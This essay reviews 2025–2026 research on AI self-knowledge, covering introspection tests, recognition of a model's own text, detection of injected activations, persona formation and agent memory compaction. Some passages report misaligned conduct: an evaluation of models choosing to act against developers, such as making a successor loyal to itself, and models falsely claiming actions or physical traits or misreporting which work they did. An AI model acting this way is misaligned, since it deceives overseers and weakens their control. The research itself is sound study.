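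In the simplest test, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a pattern that changed with every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. A neural network learned to predict the expert's actions from records of these episodes. In training, D never affected E, even indirectly.

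The network then acted for itself in episodes where setting D was the best way to control E. It carried out the experiments, used the new link and received close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best policy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value of E.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. They gave it four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could then discover by experiment that the third feature now mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

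The network avoided the self-delusion of the prize-or-frog learner because its expert also began each episode without knowing how the variables were connected.

The result narrows the claim that a learner has to act. A network that has never acted can learn a strategy for finding out what its actions do, but it has to act to use that strategy. In a follow-up test, observing the variables without intervening was not enough. The records also contained real interventions, though made by somebody else. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper come from experiments even for someone who only reads the paper. They expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

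The network's designers had already connected its outputs to the variables, so it did not need a self-model. More recent experiments have tested whether a learner has knowledge of itself.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

You can usually tell that you are hungry without watching what you do, while other people have to infer it from your behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, which means knowing your own states in a way that other people don't. Researchers test a language model for privileged access by comparing its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it.

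*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a positive result by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, so it must have used something missing from those records. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the first model may simply have simulated its own response. A thermostat could similarly predict its command at 18 degrees by applying its rule to the number 18, without containing a description of the rule.

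Other tests have found no advantage. Models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), four models wrote sentences at a low or high sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each word is picked, and then judged which setting had produced the sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that they predicted their own temperature no better than other models'. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, their answers followed the style of the text rather than the setting.

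The temperature test is hard because the software applies the setting after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network has no direct access to it. Still, a model could detect that many of the chosen words were unlikely by its own predictions, and another model could not do this as well. The results suggest that these models did not use this clue.

A fixed dataset can teach a model something about its own future output. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to make the first or second word of its reply one of 50 arbitrary labels. The model then got better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although its training had included no such question. But the test allowed it to produce only the 50 labels, so a model that had merely linked each question with a label would have done well without representing the label as its own.

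*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites a result that such links cannot easily explain. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions, using examples that never described the behaviour, and the models could then describe this tendency when asked.

### Recognizing one's own text

G. and Lindsey used entropy to measure how uncertain models are about the next word as they read their own and other models' text. Entropy is zero when a model is certain and grows as its probabilities spread over more words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, had lower entropy when it read its own answers to 20 prompts than when it read four other models' answers. Its base version showed almost no difference. However, the base version was reading the post-trained model's answers, not its own, so this comparison alone doesn't show that base models fail to recognize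 their own text.

A better comparison used OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage. Every version read text that it had written itself:

| Version | Difference between its own text and other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | Essentially none |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy on its own text, but only in the format of an assistant's answer |
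| After DPO | Lower entropy on its own text in every format |
| After reinforcement learning | A somewhat larger difference in every format |

The difference appeared before the model had any feedback from its own actions, although reinforcement learning increased it. G. and Lindsey suggest one possible explanation. Even a base model becomes more certain about the next word when the preceding words are unsurprising. Post-training makes the model more confident in its answers, so its own words are less surprising, which makes it more confident still. This could happen even if nothing in the model represents who wrote the text.

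Explicit reports appear to rely on a different mechanism. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food, then inserted "Haggis is" at the start of its answer. In tests like this on five topics, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone had inserted the opening. The researchers then replaced the numbers the network stored while reading the question with those it stores for "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with a stored intention.

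Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. When he inserted the word "bread" as Claude's answer, Claude's next reply called the word an accident. But if he first added the network's internal pattern for "bread" to its activity before that answer, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude's behavior resembles the comparator model of how animals recognize their own movements. This check depends on time order, because the intention has to come before the word. It also has the comparator's weakness, since Claude accepted a word it had not written because the word matched the added pattern.

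In practice, models often miss inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took harmless questions on which a model had a consistent preference, such as independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text that favoured the opposite choice. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never said that its own text had been inserted. Asking differently raised the rate for inserted reasoning to 95%. In about a quarter of the cases with inserted reasoning or an inserted earlier answer, the model returned to its usual preference even though it attributed the inserted text to itself. As in Ye's experiments, behaviour can reflect a distinction that the system does not report.

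The same researchers found that models relied on superficial clues in longer records of coding work. The test software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence of who had written the text. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied having done almost any of the work, including most of its own successes.

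G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asks whether the "self" in these tests is the network or the character it usually plays. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. It also gave a high probability for summaries by its base version. G. then had the same network write summaries in various roles and asked it, in its normal role as the Assistant, whether it had written them. The probability was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 for the pirate's. Since the network had written both, it was recognizing text that sounded like the Assistant rather than text it had produced.

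### Detecting changes to internal states

Anyone can read a model's text, so the model does not need access to anything private to recognize it. Lindsey therefore changed the network's internal activity directly. He recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produces, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference while the model answered a prompt unrelated to the word. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers might have injected a thought and asked whether it detected one.

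With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection. The base models Lindsey tested did no better than guessing, because they often reported injections that had not happened.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used versions of OLMo-3.1-32B to find out which stage of training produces this ability. The score below is the percentage of injections that the model detected minus the percentage of false alarms:

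| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more of it on the preferred answers from a set of pairs | −13.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on pairs of answers | +14.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| DPO on the base model, without supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

The highest-scoring version needed only 5,000 pairs, all from a fixed dataset. This is strong evidence that the ability does not require a model to see the effects of its own actions. The pairs do contain feedback, since somebody had to decide which answer was better. But a learner can benefit from feedback on behaviour that was not its own, as with the expert's experiments in Lampinen and colleagues' study.

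Post-training can also hide the ability. In Gemma3-27B, removing the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt. Giving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's answers about itself are therefore poor evidence of what it can detect.

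Singh and colleagues doubt that any of this is introspection, because a model that notices an injection may have noticed only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but they did not alter its internal activity directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed Lindsey's version of the test, often reported these prompts as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

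They also re-examined a test in which models predicted how strongly they favoured a remembered fact over a false statement in the prompt. Llama-3-70B had chosen the correct level out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. The classifier had no access to the network's response to the question, so success at this task is not evidence of introspection.

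*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* similarly argues that models detect an anomaly without identifying the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results partly contradict this. With the helpful document, the Qwen model's answers carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. But naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection, because adding the pattern for "bread" to a network makes it more likely to produce the word "bread".

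The injection experiments show that some models' reports depend on their internal states, but not that the models represent those states as their own. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. The report could be perfectly reliable, but the rule would not be a self-model.

### Learning about oneself from descriptions

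Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person who sees only the video from dozens of security cameras and has to work out which figure is them. They could learn the colour of their hair and look for someone who matches, or they could wave a hand and see who waves. Similarly, a model can learn about itself from descriptions in text or from feedback on its actions.

Descriptions in training data can have large effects on a model's behavior. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

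In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how descriptions of AI systems affect a model when they are included from the start of training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, and for one of them they added stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text. The test questions described situations in which an AI could act against its developers' wishes, such as by making its successor loyal to itself. The model with the added text chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. On topics that the added text did not cover, the figures were 6% and 40%. After both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9% and 34%.

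These models may have learned about themselves from descriptions, or they may have learned to play a character. Marks and colleagues favour a version of the second reading, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) supports this view, because training a model on stories about human characters can give the Assistant their traits, even though the stories contain no information about the model. The character can also be wrong about the system that plays it. OpenAI's o3 sometimes reported having run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

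*Who Put the I in AI?* adds that post-training rewards answers that people or other models prefer, without checking the model's statements about itself against its internal states. A false statement can therefore persist if it sounds right.

The two readings are compatible for behaviour but not for other facts. Suppose a thermostat follows a note on its casing. If the note reads "this thermostat turns the heater on below 19 degrees", the thermostat makes the note true by following it, and has a usable description of itself. If the note reads "the battery is full", following it does not charge the battery. A model can likewise make "Pangolin responds in German" true by responding in German, but saying that it owns a laptop does not make that true.

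A description also needs a link to the system it describes. In the Pangolin experiment, the prompt provided this link by telling the model which character to be. Feedback from the system's own actions could also establish the link, and it could correct false beliefs about what the system can do. The causal loop among Ye's four conditions is therefore one route to a self-model, and a designer can provide part of that model by other means.

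### Memory that changes between steps

A model working as an agent receives constant feedback but may lose the record of it. Its context window, the text it can process at once, has a fixed size. When the window fills up, the surrounding software often replaces older messages with a summary, a process developers call compaction.

In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) triggered a compaction and asked the agent whether it had experienced one. The agent said no. It accurately described the summary in its context, but said it was a briefing from the start of the conversation. Waites points out that to recognize the compaction, the agent would need to remember having no summary and then having one, and compaction erases that memory. When he added a count of compactions to the context, the agent answered correctly.

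This is a single demonstration, but it reverses the usual argument for feedback. The agent had an ordered record of its conversation, but something outside the agent had edited that record, so the agent formed a false picture of itself. A one-line description from a process that had kept count worked better than the record did.

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, describe a different problem. An agent's name, role, goals and rules may each be in its context at some point without ever being there together. Write ◇p for "p is true at some step in this period". Then

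◇(p and q) implies ◇p and ◇q, but ◇p and ◇q do not imply ◇(p and q)

Suppose an agent's software loads a privacy rule into the context at one step, then removes it to make room for a customer's request at the next. The agent can correctly answer a question about its privacy rule at the first step and a question about its task at the second. But the rule has no influence when the agent decides what to send the customer.

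Perrier and Bennett call this the temporal gap and propose two scores to measure it. The weak score is the proportion of periods in which every part of the agent's identity appears at some step, and the strong score is the proportion in which all the parts appear at the same step. If the rule and the request both appear in nine periods out of ten but at the same step in only four, the weak score is 0.9 and the strong score is 0.4. Testing for each part separately would miss the difference.

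They connect the gap to the open question of whether all the parts of a moment of conscious experience must be present at once or can be spread over a short period. Nobody can directly observe whether an agent has such moments, so the scores cannot resolve that question, but they can show whether an agent's rules are present when it acts.

The theorem shows that the gap is possible, not that it is common. Many agents avoid it for their most important rules by keeping those rules in the context at every step. Having a rule in the context is necessary but not sufficient, because the model can still fail to follow it. An agent also doesn't need its whole identity for every decision. When it sends a customer's records, for example, it needs the privacy rule but not its own name.
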